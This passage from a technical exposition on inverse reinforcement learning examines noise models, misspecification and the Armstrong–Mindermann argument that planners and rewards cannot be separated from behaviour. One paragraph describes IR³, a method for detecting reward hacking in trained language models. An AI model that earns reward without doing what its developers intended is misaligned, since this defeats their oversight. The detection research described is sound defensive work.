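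Suppose the influences are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, which statisticians use for the largest of many random quantities. With scale σ,

P( ε ≤ x ) = exp( −exp( −x/σ ) )

The probability that every action's total is at most x is the product of one such term per action:

Π_b exp( −exp( −(x − Q(s, b))/σ ) ) = exp( −S exp( −x/σ ) ), where S = Σ_b exp( Q(s, b)/σ )

The best total therefore also follows a Gumbel distribution, shifted by σ log S, which is the soft value of the state. To find the probability that action a is best, we take the density of its total at x, multiply by the probability that all the other totals are lower, and integrate over x:

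P(a) = ∫ (1/σ) exp( (Q(s, a) − x)/σ ) exp( −S exp( −x/σ ) ) dx = exp( Q(s, a)/σ ) / S

With σ equal to 1, this is the soft policy. If we shift the influences so that they average zero, the expected influence on a chosen action is −σ log π(a | s). For a driver who goes to town B with probability 0.73, that is 0.31 when the driver chooses B and 1.31 when the driver chooses A, because the driver needs a stronger hidden reason to choose the option that is usually worse. The average over both choices, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.58. This is the entropy of the policy, so the entropy bonus is the expected influence on the action the driver chooses.

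The derivation requires that the hidden influences be independent from one step to the next and that the driver know the true transition probabilities. A lasting fear of motorways, for example, violates the independence assumption because it is hidden from the observer but is the same every morning. Rawat and Rust call the Gumbel form and the independence over time restrictive, and explain that economists adopted them largely to keep the calculation manageable.

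### A taste for randomness, or plain error

The economists' driver gains nothing from randomness itself, whereas the entropy bonus in inverse reinforcement learning is usually a direct preference for mixing actions. Rawat and Rust see no clear reason why anyone would have such a preference. They also describe a derivation by Matejka and McKay, limited to a single choice, in which the entropy term is a penalty for gathering information about the options. Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian method treats the randomness as error. All of these accounts can give the same probabilities for a one-off choice.

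They can disagree about what is good for the driver. Suppose the city closes the five-minute detour that the driver, with a weight of −0.28 per minute, chooses on 2 trips out of 10.

| Why the driver takes the detour | Effect of closing it, per trip |
|---|---|
| Hidden reasons | A loss worth 0.8 minutes |
| A taste for randomness | A loss worth 0.8 minutes |
| Error | A gain of 1 minute |

If the driver has hidden reasons for taking the detour, it is worth keeping, because the driver uses it only when it is the better choice. If the driver takes it by mistake, closing it saves five minutes on one trip in five. The record of trips fits all three explanations equally well, so the city can't tell from it whether closing the detour would help.

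### Noise level and reward scale

The probabilities depend only on Q/σ, so a driver with an inferred weight of −0.14 per minute may mind driving half as much as one with a weight of −0.28, or may mind it equally and choose twice as noisily. Adding up different people's inferred rewards therefore requires an assumption about how noisy each person is.

Ratios within one person's reward do not have this problem. If the weights are −0.28 per minute and −0.14 per turn, a turn is as bad as half a minute at any noise level. Villin and colleagues show that a demonstrator whose noise level differs from the assumed one follows the soft policy for a rescaled reward. The resulting loss grows with the square of the mismatch, so a small error in the noise level causes little loss.

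This holds only if the noise is the same everywhere. Suppose the driver is tired at night and chooses twice as noisily. If the observer records night minutes as a separate feature, the weight on those minutes will be −0.14, and the driver will appear to dislike night driving less than day driving.

The same issue arises in training language models from human feedback, where people compare pairs of answers and engineers fit a reward to their choices. The usual model is

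P(answer 1 preferred) = 1 / ( 1 + exp( −β( r₁ − r₂ ) ) )

where β, the rationality parameter, plays the role of 1/σ. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) points out that standard practice fixes one β for all the feedback, and proposes changing it to offset cognitive bias. If two answers start with equal rewards, a comparison with β at 0.5 moves the rewards half as far as one with β at 1. This reduces the influence of a biased judgement, but a positive β still moves the rewards in the direction of the bias.

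### Another entropy, another kind of noise

The exponential form comes from using Shannon entropy. Lee, Choi and Oh, in *Maximum Causal Tsallis Entropy Imitation Learning*, replace it with

W(π) = ½ E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( 1 − π(aₜ | sₜ) ) ]

and keep the feature-matching constraint. The solution is a sparsemax policy:

π(a | s) = max( Q(s, a)/α − τ(s), 0 )

Here α sets the amount of noise, and τ(s) is a threshold that makes the probabilities sum to one. Any action below the threshold has a probability of exactly zero.

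When a driver chooses between two roads and α is 1, the probability of taking the detour is (1 + d)/2, where d is the detour's reward minus the direct road's, as long as d is between −1 and 1. A driver who takes the five-minute detour on a fifth of trips therefore has a weight of −0.12 per minute, compared with −0.28 under the soft policy. The table shows what each model predicts for detours of other lengths. The last column is for a driver who always intends to take the direct road but slips on a fifth of trips, however long the detour is.

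| Length of detour | Soft policy | Sparsemax policy | Constant slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| 5 minutes | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 10 minutes | 0.06 | 0 | 0.20 |

All three match the recorded trips exactly, so those trips cannot show which form of noise is right.

Sparsemax also handles a driver who never takes the detour, for whom the soft policy's weight falls without limit. Any weight of −0.2 or lower fits this driver perfectly under sparsemax, so the calculation can stop, but the data no longer determine how strongly the driver dislikes driving.

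Lee and colleagues made the change because the soft policy gives too much probability to actions an expert would never take, especially when there are many of them. If one action's value is 3 higher than that of each of 100 others, the soft policy takes it only 17 percent of the time, while sparsemax always takes it. Their algorithm earned higher average returns than existing methods on four simulated control problems. These results are evidence that the algorithm imitates well, but they are not evidence that human errors follow a sparsemax distribution.

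The argument from cautious forecasting is no reason to prefer the soft policy either. Lee and colleagues prove that their policy minimises the worst-case Brier score, which penalises the squared difference between forecast and outcome. Choosing between the two forms of noise therefore means choosing how to penalise forecast errors.

### When the assumed model is wrong

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors about the demonstrator are harmless. They suppose that the observer has unlimited data and finds a reward that reproduces the behaviour under the observer's model, but that the demonstrator follows a different model. They ask whether the inferred reward has the same optimal policies as the true one or, more strictly, ranks all policies in the same order. An error is harmless in either sense exactly when the demonstrator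 always behaves as the observer's model would predict for some reward equivalent to the true one in that sense.

| Observer's model | Errors that preserve the ranking of all policies | Errors that preserve the optimal policies |
|---|---|---|
| The demonstrator is optimal | None | None |
| Noise around optimal values | Wrong noise level only | Any, if every action is possible and the best are most likely |
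| Maximum causal entropy | Wrong noise level only | Some, but with no simple description |

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restates the result for maximum causal entropy. The middle row is Ramachandran and Amir's model, in which the noisy demonstrator values each action as if all later choices will be optimal. In the causal entropy model, the demonstrator also values the freedom to choose later, so its most common action need not be the best.

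On the map with a direct road and a road that later splits in two, a wrong assumption about the driver can reverse the inferred preference. Suppose the driver considers either branch of the splitting road better than the direct road by 0.4, and chooses noisily at the first junction by comparing the best route each way. The driver then takes the splitting road on 60 percent of trips. The causal entropy model predicts 67 percent even for a driver who finds all three routes equally good, so an observer using it would wrongly infer that the direct road is better by 0.29. The error comes from the observer's assumption about what the driver expects to do at the next junction, since the driver is noisily rational, as the observer assumed.

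Skalse and Abate also prove that all the standard models fail if the observer has the wrong discount factor or transition probabilities. In 2022 they expected nearly correct values for these to give a nearly correct reward, but Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, found that this isn't guaranteed when rewards are unrestricted. Their distance between rewards ignores potential shaping and scale, and runs from 0 when two rewards rank policies the same way to 1 when they rank them in the opposite order. However small the observer's error is, the distance isn't guaranteed to be below 0.5.

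We can see why in the two-town example, where the driver has a discount factor of 0.9 and earns 1 for choosing "go to B". Suppose the observer assumes 0.89. Shaping the reward with a potential of 200 at B then appears to leave the driver's best choices unchanged. The shaped reward is 179 for going from A to B, −200 for going back and −21 for staying in B. An optimal driver with this reward would go to B and stay there if the discount factor were 0.89, but would stay in A with the true factor of 0.9.

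The example depends on enormous rewards that almost cancel. If the potential can be at most 10, the discount factor has to be wrong by more than 0.1 before the preference reverses. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the set of rewards might avoid some of their negative results, as long as the true reward is still in the set. This is one practical reason to penalize large or complicated rewards. In their 2022 paper, they point out that if the true reward is probably sparse and the algorithm returns a sparse reward, the observer's model only has to tolerate errors within the set of sparse rewards.

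The 2024 paper also covers small errors in the observed policy. For any model in which the policy changes smoothly with the reward, including maximum causal entropy, a tiny change in the policy can almost reverse the inferred ranking. Suppose a driver prefers the left road by 0.01 and takes it on 50.25 percent of trips. An observer who records 49.75 percent will infer that the driver prefers the right road. The mistake matters very little if the driver is nearly indifferent. But a very noisy driver with strong preferences would produce the same percentages, and the observer can't tell the two apart without knowing the noise level.

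### How large the errors are in practice

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They too begin with a worst case, showing that for any dataset with continuous actions, they can construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the observer assumes but whose reward the observer gets badly wrong. This person has a huge bias towards precisely the actions in the dataset, a coincidence they consider unlikely in practice.

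Their positive result assumes that the log probability of every action is curved enough as a function of the reward parameters θ. If c is the minimum curvature, then

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the true and assumed policies

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over the states the person visits. A better model of the person lowers this divergence, and so lowers the limit on the error. The limit also depends on c, which can be no larger than the curvature at any weight the observer considers possible. For the driver with the five-minute detour, the curvature is 4 at a weight of −0.28 per minute, but only 0.17 at a weight of −1, where the driver almost never takes the detour. Allowing weights as low as −1 therefore raises the factor 2/c from 0.5 to 12.

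Hong and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the divergence that a wrong discount factor can cause. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, the limit is 3.6. A driver who chooses B with probability 0.73 has a divergence of only 0.11 from a coin toss. The limit is correct but too loose to be reassuring when the demonstrator is patient.

They then tested several biases in simulation. In three gridworlds, a simulated person could stop at a nearby waypoint worth 1 or continue past lava to a more valuable goal, and each move had a 30 percent chance of going in an unintended direction. The person either underestimated that chance or cared too little about the future. In a spacecraft-landing game, the observer had to infer where the landing pad was from players who misjudged the engines or were still learning. In each case, small errors in the model of the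 person led to small errors in the inferred reward.

Ten people played the landing game and often crashed because they did not allow properly for gravity. Hong and colleagues trained a policy to copy the pooled games and treated it as the true human policy. They moved the observer's model in steps from near-optimal play towards this copy, and the error in the inferred location shrank as the model improved. This is useful evidence that the error doesn't suddenly grow as the model gets better. However, the observer had only one number to infer, and people using the method in practice don't have a copy of the true policy to move towards.

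Skalse and Abate object that the result measures the distance between reward parameters directly. A tiny reward and its negative are close by this measure, yet rank all policies in opposite orders. They add that the analysis assumes a single best-fitting reward, which real problems rarely have, and that it leaves open when the curvature condition holds. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem where the condition fails, and warn that relying on the result there could lead to catastrophically bad inferences. The two groups agree on the mathematics but disagree about which errors are likely. A user who fits a few well-chosen weights is closer to meeting the conditions of the optimistic result than one who fits a separate reward for each state and action.

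*Human irrationality* (2021), by Chan, Critch and Dragan, compared an observer who knew the demonstrator's type of irrationality with one who always assumed noisy rationality. In random decision problems and a driving simulation, the wrong assumption harmed inference far more than the irrationality itself did, and some irrationalities made inference easier when the observer knew about them. In one gridworld, a demonstrator who could plan only four steps ahead walked to a nearby reward because a better one was out of that range. The observer who assumed noisy rationality concluded that the nearby reward was almost as good.

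### Evidence from people and language models

*People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025) compared models of how people choose moves in games they have not played before. One model looks only a little way ahead, scores each move by progress towards winning and blocking the opponent, and then chooses with softmax probabilities. It captured people's choices much better than its more sophisticated rivals, including a tree search run for 10,000 iterations. This supports the softmax part of the assumption, but the model's values come from shallow planning, whereas soft value iteration assumes that the player takes the whole future into account.

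Wrong beliefs can also look like preferences. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study of professional tennis players by Anderson and co-workers, who could take the reward as known, with 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. This let them estimate the servers' beliefs, and they attributed suboptimal serving to distorted beliefs about how a serve's direction affects the chance of winning. An observer who assumed the servers' beliefs were accurate would have had to explain the same serves as a preference for certain directions.

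When beliefs and noise are both unknown, choices alone may not separate them. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025) fitted a logit model, which has the same softmax form, to people's choices between two options in experiments on updating probabilities. The results for 221 subjects in California were roughly similar to those for subjects in Wisconsin. According to the paper, estimates of how many subjects hold approximately correct beliefs still call for caution, because two-way choices do not fully reveal those beliefs. The paper reports more confidence in its estimate of how inefficient the choices were overall, because that calculation needs only the choice frequencies.

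*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers demonstrators who are still learning, and whose average regret (the reward they lose by not acting optimally) shrinks to zero over time. In general, an observer can learn only which action such an agent prefers in each state. The paper proves limits on the error in the inferred reward if the learner is noisily rational, but points out that a perfectly noisily rational learner would already have to know the exact value of every action.

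The main reply to these doubts is that models with softmax choices often predict well, sometimes even after conditions change. Rawat and Rust cite a 2006 study by Todd and Wolpin and a 2026 study of serialised fiction readers by Lee, Sudhir and Wang. Both teams fitted a model to a field experiment's control group and accurately predicted how the treatment group's behaviour would change. Such a prediction is much stronger evidence than a good fit to existing behaviour. However, the predictions also relied on assumptions other than softmax choice. For example, the fiction study fixed the reward for giving up on a story at zero.

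Language models are a special case because engineers know how they trained them. If training maximises a reward minus a penalty for departing from the initial policy π₀, the best policy is exactly a softmax relative to π₀. *IR³* (2026) uses this relation to recover a reward from a trained model and look for reward hacking, which means earning a high reward without doing what the engineers intended. It takes one answer from the trained model and K answers from the initial one, and learns a reward R that identifies the trained model's answer. Under the softmax assumption, the probability that answer i is the trained model's is

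exp( Rᵢ ) / Σⱼ exp( Rⱼ )

The initial policy's probabilities cancel, so nobody has to compute them. The assumption here is that training came close to its optimum, which is easier to defend than a claim about human psychology. However, *IR³* applies this assumption without testing it.

### Checks on held-out behaviour

A user can start by withholding some of the demonstrations and comparing the probabilities that different models assign to them. Useful alternatives to the maximum causal entropy model include a table of past action frequencies, a short-sighted planner and a model with a different form of noise. The comparison tests the assumption about the demonstrator only if the features restrict the reward, since an unrestricted reward can fit almost any behaviour.

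The withheld trips should include choices on which the models disagree. For the driver with the five-minute detour, more trips with the same choice would never distinguish the soft policy from sparsemax. If the detour takes ten minutes, a driver who follows the soft policy has a 95 percent chance of taking it at least once in 50 trips, while one who follows sparsemax would never take it.

A model can also have a high average score and still get the most important choice wrong. Suppose a student driver drives the same dull practice loop for 99 days and takes a driving test on the hundredth. A model in which the student enjoys the loop is right on 99 of the 100 days. A model that includes the test but slightly misjudges the student's schedule could score worse, even though it has the right goal. The user should therefore score the rare, decisive choices separately.

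### Residuals by state

The next check is to look for states where the fit is poor. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) defines a policy stability gap, which adds up, over all states, the divergence between an agent's observed policy and the soft policy for the inferred reward. With several agents, the gap is the largest of the agents' sums. It is zero if every agent follows its soft policy exactly. The separate terms are more useful for diagnosis than the total because they show in which states the model fails.

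Each term needs to take account of the number of observations. If the driver chose between two roads n times in some state, the user can calculate

2n × D( observed ‖ predicted )

using natural logarithms. When the model is correct and its weights come from other data, this exceeds 3.8 only about 5 percent of the time. Suppose the model predicts the detour on 20 percent of trips and the driver takes it on 35 out of 100. The result is 12, which is strong evidence against the model at that junction. With 7 trips out of 20, the percentage is the same but the result is only 2.4. A user who checks hundreds of junctions should expect some to exceed 3.8 by chance and should set a higher threshold.

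Patterns in the residuals suggest what is wrong. Errors that occur only at night suggest that the noise level varies. Errors just before a road that often floods suggest that the driver has different beliefs about flooding. Consecutive trips by the same driver can also show whether the hidden influences are lasting differences between people. If each driver takes the detour independently on 20 percent of trips, two detours in a row should occur 4 percent of the time. If lasting differences lead a fifth of drivers to always take it and the rest never to, the figure should be 20 percent.

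### Behaviour in a changed environment

The most demanding check is to fit the model before a change and predict what happens after it. In the two-town example, once the road becomes unreliable, the prediction for a driver in B is 0.82 if the reward is for being in B and 0.73 if it is for choosing "go to B". An observer who assumed the wrong reward would need about 180 choices made in B to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the error. A correct prediction supports the reward and the model of the demonstrator together, but an incorrect one does not show which of them is wrong, and the driver may also not know that the road has become unreliable.

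Changing the stakes is a more direct test of the noise. Suppose an experimenter doubles how much the extra five minutes matter to the driver, for example by paying the driver to arrive early. The soft policy predicts that the detour's share of trips will fall from 20 percent to 6 percent, and sparsemax predicts a fall to zero. If the share stays at 20 percent, the detours are slips that do not depend on the stakes, and the inferred weight of −0.28 per minute does not measure how much the driver minds the time.

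## When the demonstrator's way of planning is also unknown

An observer who finds that a driver's detours are slips has to replace the soft policy with another model of how the driver decides, but nobody has a complete list of human biases to choose from. The observer could instead consider every possible pair of a planner (a map from a reward function to behaviour) and a reward function, and use a simplicity prior to choose among the pairs that fit the driver's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argued that this cannot work.

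### Any reward fits any behaviour

In their framework, a person has a reward function r and a planner p, which contains all the person's skills and biases. The planner turns the reward into a policy:

p(r) = π

A pair (p, r) of a planner and a reward is compatible with a policy if it produces that policy. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows the environment and the entire policy, meaning what the person would do in every state, so more data cannot help. A second environment or a known deadline narrowed the set of rewards when the planner was fixed, but neither helps here because an unrestricted planner can respond differently to each situation.

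Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward r, some planner p satisfies p(r) = π. This is true because p can be the planner that returns π whatever reward it receives.

Suppose a chess player wins most games but makes some mistakes. The natural explanation is that the player wants to win but plans imperfectly. The player might instead want to lose, and plan so badly that most games end in a win. Or the player might only want to move the knights as often as possible, and be bad at that. With a suitable planner, each explanation correctly predicts every move in every position.

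An assistant who doesn't know which explanation is right cannot play safe either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof by Everitt and co-workers that every policy has, for some reward, at least half the largest possible regret (the return lost by not acting optimally). We can see why by adding up a policy's regret under a reward and under its negative. The policy's own returns cancel, which leaves

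Reg(π, r) + Reg(π, −r) = (best return under r) − (worst return under r)

At least one of the two regrets must be at least half of this gap. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, an assistant who always helps the player win has a regret of 2 when the player wants to lose. An assistant who helps the player win half the games has a regret of 1 whether the player wants to win or lose.

### Three degenerate pairs

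Theorems of this kind, which show that nothing can be learned without assumptions, are common in machine learning, and a simplicity prior is usually enough to make learning possible. But a planner that returns the same moves for any reward need not have a long description, even though it looks contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann show this by building three compatible planner-reward pairs directly from the policy.

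The indifferent planner ignores the reward and follows π. It is paired with a reward of zero, so on this account the chess player wants nothing and simply makes these moves.

The greedy planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Its partner is the reward

r_π(s, a) = 1 if a = π(s), and 0 otherwise

This player wants only to make the moves that the player in fact makes. The reward is a close relative of the log-policy reward.

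The last pair negates both the greedy planner and its reward function. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that does with a reward function r what p would do with −r, that is, (−p)(r) = p(−r). Then (−p)(−r) = p(r), so negating both leaves the behavior unchanged. The negated greedy planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the negated reward function gives −1 to every move the player makes, which means this pair describes a player who always makes moves it dislikes.

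### Why the degenerate pairs are short

Let K(p, r) be the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs the pair. We can convert a program for any compatible pair into a program for a degenerate one by applying p to r, which gives π, then wrapping π in a short instruction, such as "ignore the reward and do this", and adding a trivial reward. For the greedy pair, the instruction is a loop that looks for the largest number.

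Let c be the most bits that any of these conversions can add, counting the negation of a pair as one of them. If (p*, r*) is the simplest compatible pair, then

K(indifferent planner, 0) ≤ K(p*, r*) + c

The same inequality holds for the other two degenerate pairs. No compatible pair is shorter than (p*, r*), so all three are within c bits of the minimum. Also, negating a pair twice gives back the original, so neither version can be much longer than the other:

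| K(−p, −r) − K(p, r) | ≤ c

This second result applies to every pair, including the one that correctly describes the person.

The size of c depends on the language. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language c-reasonable if the conversions add at most c bits, and reasonable if c seems low enough. They acknowledge that the theorem fails in some languages, such as one with a single symbol for the correct pair. What makes a language reasonable is an open problem. The proof therefore covers only languages in which these conversions are short, and it does not show that everyone should use such a language.

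### Trying to win or failing to lose

Each extra bit halves the prior, so explanations within c bits of the minimum can still differ in probability. Suppose the chess player imagines pseudo-random continuations of each legal move and picks the move with the highest average reward. In a language where this planner takes 500 bits and the reward "1 for a win, −1 for a loss" takes 20, the lengths might be as follows.

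| Planner | Reward | Bits | Prior, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the highest average | 1 for a win, −1 for a loss | 500 + 20 = 520 | 1 |
| Pick the lowest average | −1 for a win, 1 for a loss | 500 + 20 = 520 | 1 |
| Ignore the reward and make these moves | 0 | 530 + 2 = 532 | 1 in 4,096 |
| Pick the highest immediate reward | 1 for each of these moves | 15 + 530 = 545 | 1 in 34 million |
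| Pick the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each of these moves | 15 + 531 = 546 | 1 in 67 million |

In the last three rows, the shortest way to specify "these moves" is to include the program from the first row. The prior therefore makes all three degenerate pairs improbable here, even though each is within 26 bits of the minimum.

A simplicity prior cannot distinguish a player who is trying to win from one who is trying to lose but always picks the worst move for that goal. The two descriptions are equally long, because "highest" and "lowest" take the same number of bits, and so do the two rewards. If a language used five extra bits for the minus signs in the second description, the prior would favour trying to win by 32 to 1, but that ratio would come from the language, and observing more games would not change it. Asking the player doesn't help either, because saying "I want to win"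 is one more action, and a player who wants to lose but always picks the worst action for that goal would say it too.

### Whether the reasonable pair is longer

A simplicity prior prefers a degenerate pair only if the pair that people would consider reasonable is well above the minimum length. Suppose a coach's account of what a human player wants, and which moves are mistakes, takes 100 bits more than the shortest program that reproduces the moves. If the indifferent pair takes only 12 bits more than that program, it is 2⁸⁸ times as probable as the coach's account. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that something like this is true of people, and they give informal arguments for it.

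One argument is that human irrationality is complicated. In an experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair has to specify the size of such effects in every state, because anyone who has the pair can calculate the person's regret in that state. The degenerate pairs contain no such detail, because the person never makes a mistake under the indifferent and greedy pairs, and every action is equally bad under the negated pair.

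Another argument is that judgements of rationality depend on who makes them. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In a study of the Allais paradox, a puzzle about risky choices, people disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A reasonable planner-reward pair would therefore include information about the judge as well as the person. Armstrong and Mindermann add that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to derive preferences from behaviour but have not found one.

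These arguments show that the reasonable pair is long, but the conjecture is that it is longer than the shortest program for the behaviour, and that program may be long too. A human brain is complicated, and the shortest way to reproduce its behaviour may be to describe what the person wants and how the person plans. In the chess table, the first row is both the natural explanation and the shortest. If the same is true of people, the degenerate pairs have to contain the reasonable one and are slightly longer.

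*Preferences and biases, the information argument* restates the conjecture more simply. Preferences and biases together contain more information than the full policy, so an observer needs extra information to infer them. But a program can reveal more than its output does and still be the shortest program for that output. For example, the planner and reward in the first row of the table show which moves are mistakes, which a list of the moves alone does not, yet no shorter program produces the list. The restated argument works only if no short calculation leads from the policy to the biases, which is the conjecture itself. The history of failed attempts is some evidence for it. The shortest program for a person's behaviour also probably doesn't divide neatly into a planner and a reward, in which case the observer would still have to decide where to divide it.

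NIPS accepted *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* in 2018, but the reviewers raised related doubts. One objected that the paper makes strong claims about people but includes no experiments with them. This objection matters little for the theorems, which cover all policies, but more for the conjecture. Another wrote that the no-free-lunch theorem added little to the result by Everitt and co-workers, and asked for an upper limit on the constant, because without one "close to the minimum" could mean very little. The draft also assumed, without justification, that the biases remain complex even when the policy is known. The reviewer found the authors' explanation of this assumption convincing and raised the paper's score. The later version presents the claim as a conjecture.

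### A comparison with physics

The same construction works in physics, which suggests that the argument may prove too much. A physicist explains a history of events by combining initial conditions with laws. A degenerate explanation has empty initial conditions and a law that lists every event. The length of this explanation is also within a constant of the minimum, yet few people conclude that Occam's razor is useless to physicists.

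*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up to the paper, discusses two theories of gravity that make identical predictions. No evidence can change their relative probability, but this doesn't matter in practice because either one can be used to make predictions. The choice does matter for theories about preferences. "The player is trying to win" and "the player is trying to lose but failing" predict the same moves, but an assistant who believes the first will suggest strong moves and one who believes the second will suggest blunders.

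The comparison with physics is a good reason to doubt that the degenerate pairs would beat a reasonable pair, but it doesn't help with the negated pair. An observer can ignore the negated pair when predicting behaviour, but not when trying to help the demonstrator.

### Changing the measure of simplicity

A measure that also counts computing time might do better. The greedy planner has to run the policy once for each legal move to find the one that earns 1. With 30 legal moves, a measure that adds the logarithm of the running time gives the greedy pair about five extra bits. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the indifferent planner runs the policy only once, so it gets no extra bits. They also sketch a proof that the greedy pair's complexity stays low if planners have access to the program that computes the reward, because a planner could find the policy inside it and run that once.

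Limiting the length of only the planner or only the reward still allows at least one degenerate pair, because each degenerate pair has one trivial part. Requiring the two parts to have similar lengths would exclude all three. But another pair could meet that requirement by treating the player as indifferent when playing White and greedy when playing Black, which splits the description between the planner and the reward.

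A comment on *reward learning summary* proposes an "evolutionary prior", which makes a planner more probable if it would earn a high return, on average, under simple rewards drawn at random. This lowers the probability of the indifferent planner, which ignores rewards, and lowers it even more for planners that do the opposite of what a reward requires. But a perfectly rational planner gets the highest score, and it fits any policy if the reward is −1 for each departure from that policy. This planner-reward pair is about as short as the greedy one, and it describes a chess player who never makes a mistake. The evolutionary prior is mainly useful for determining the sign of the reward.

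### Learning the planner from data

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the planner with a neural network. They assumed that the demonstrator plans in the same way in similar environments, and they used regularisation to keep the planner simple. They point out that these assumptions are not enough to identify the reward, because a demonstrator who maximises a reward is indistinguishable from one who minimises its negative. They therefore tested two further assumptions. One is that the observer knows the demonstrator's rewards in some tasks. The other is that the demonstrator is close to optimal, so they first trained the network to imitate an optimal planner and then adjusted the planner and the rewards together.

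The researchers simulated 12 demonstrators on random grids of 14 by 14 squares. Some gave in to nearby temptations, some looked only a few steps ahead, and others misjudged the chance of slipping. Each method learned from 8,000 demonstrations. The first column shows how much of the maximum reward an agent obtained when it planned optimally for the inferred reward, averaged over all 12 demonstrators. The second shows how often each method predicted the optimal demonstrator's action after the walls had moved.

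| Method | Share of maximum reward | Actions predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Assume an optimal demonstrator | 67.0% | 61.3% |
| Assume a noisily rational one | 79.7% | 59.8% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, starting near optimal | 86.4% | 63.6% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, without that start | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The last method predicted actions best but learned almost nothing useful about the reward. It scored 2.6 percent for each of the 12 demonstrators, as one would expect if the inferred rewards had little to do with the behaviour. Had it learned the negated reward, it would have scored far below zero. This is a practical example of what Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem allows. It also shows that predicting behaviour in a changed environment is a weaker test when the planner is free, because this method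 passed the test and still got the reward wrong.

The results in the middle rows are more encouraging, because methods that made only a fairly weak assumption about the demonstrator beat both standard models on average. But the learned planners lose some accuracy because the network only approximates planning. When the demonstrator was optimal, they recovered about 87 percent of the maximum reward, compared with 98.1 percent for an exact planner that assumed optimality. That same exact planner recovered only 8.7 percent when the demonstrator was noisily rational. Shah and colleagues conclude that observers need something between full flexibility and a fixed model, although their evidence comes entirely from small simulated problems.

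The demonstrator's internal workings can also provide evidence about its reward. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who calls a bet. She may want to win money from Bob or to flatter him by losing, and in this hand the two rewards are exact negatives of each other. If her program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above one half, she seems to want the money. If it estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls when it is below one half, she seems to want him to win. Both programs can produce the same action here, so the program provides evidence that the action alone cannot. This works only if the variable named "chance of winning" really represents her chance of winning, which is itself hard to establish in a human brain.

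### Scoring how well a goal explains behaviour

A simplicity prior is more useful when the planner is mostly specified in advance. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two kinds of explanation for a system's behaviour. A device is a direct rule from inputs to outputs, much like an indifferent planner. An agent has a goal and acts optimally, except for errors at some unknown rate. The general version of the theory places a simplicity prior on both devices and goals, and uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the system is an agent.

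Their experiment used a simpler version, with a triangle moving around a grid and four balloons as possible goals. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the agent explanation was about 940 times as probable as the device explanation. When it ran in circles, the device explanation was more than 200 million times as probable. These results are sensible, but every candidate goal was to reach a balloon, so the comparison left out the possibility that the triangle was trying to avoid the balloon and failing.

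Orseau and colleagues also found a limit that matches Armstrong and Mindermann's constant. A device can contain a planner and a goal, so describing an agent as a device adds at most the length of the program that interprets agents. They suggest that a prior that also counts computing time would penalize such devices more. But if the prior penalizes planning in devices and not in agents, almost everything may look like an agent, so they suggest an extra penalty on complicated goals.

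MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, built a score directly on maximum causal entropy. For a given reward function, they find the soft policy π_β that best predicts the behaviour, where β is the rationality parameter, and compare it with choosing at random among n actions:

score = max over β of E[ Σₜ ( log π_β(aₜ | sₜ) − log(1/n) ) ]

In their example, a mouse can go left or right and moves towards the cheese 80 percent of the time. If getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it −1, the best β is log 2. The average log probability is then −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a random guess, so the score is 0.19. But β can also be negative. If the two rewards are swapped and β is −log 2, the predicted behaviour is the same, so the score is also 0.19.

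MacDermott and colleagues describe choosing the highest-entropy policy as a way to minimise unnecessary assumptions, "following Occam's razor". This does little to identify a goal, since their own measure gives the same score to wanting the cheese and wanting to avoid it. They note that one could make the score negative whenever the behaviour does worse than chance on the reward. This separates the two goals by assuming that agents tend to succeed, which is reasonable but does not come from the data.

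The greedy pair appears here too, because every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for the goal of taking its own actions. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by leaving actions out of the goal, and mention penalising complex goals as an alternative. That penalty would work against a reward that contains the whole policy, but it would not distinguish a goal from its negative, because the two are about equally complex.

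*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) goes further and argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because any score reflects how well a chosen formal model fits the system. One reason it gives is that goals can be specified in more or less detail, such as winning a match or winning it within a certain time. A simplicity prior can help with this problem. "Win" is a shorter description than "win in under 40 moves", so the longer goal has to predict the player's moves better to make up for its extra bits. The paper's broader conclusion agrees with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. The score is definite once someone has chosen a planner, but the behaviour does not determine which planner to choose.

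### Fixing the planner in advance

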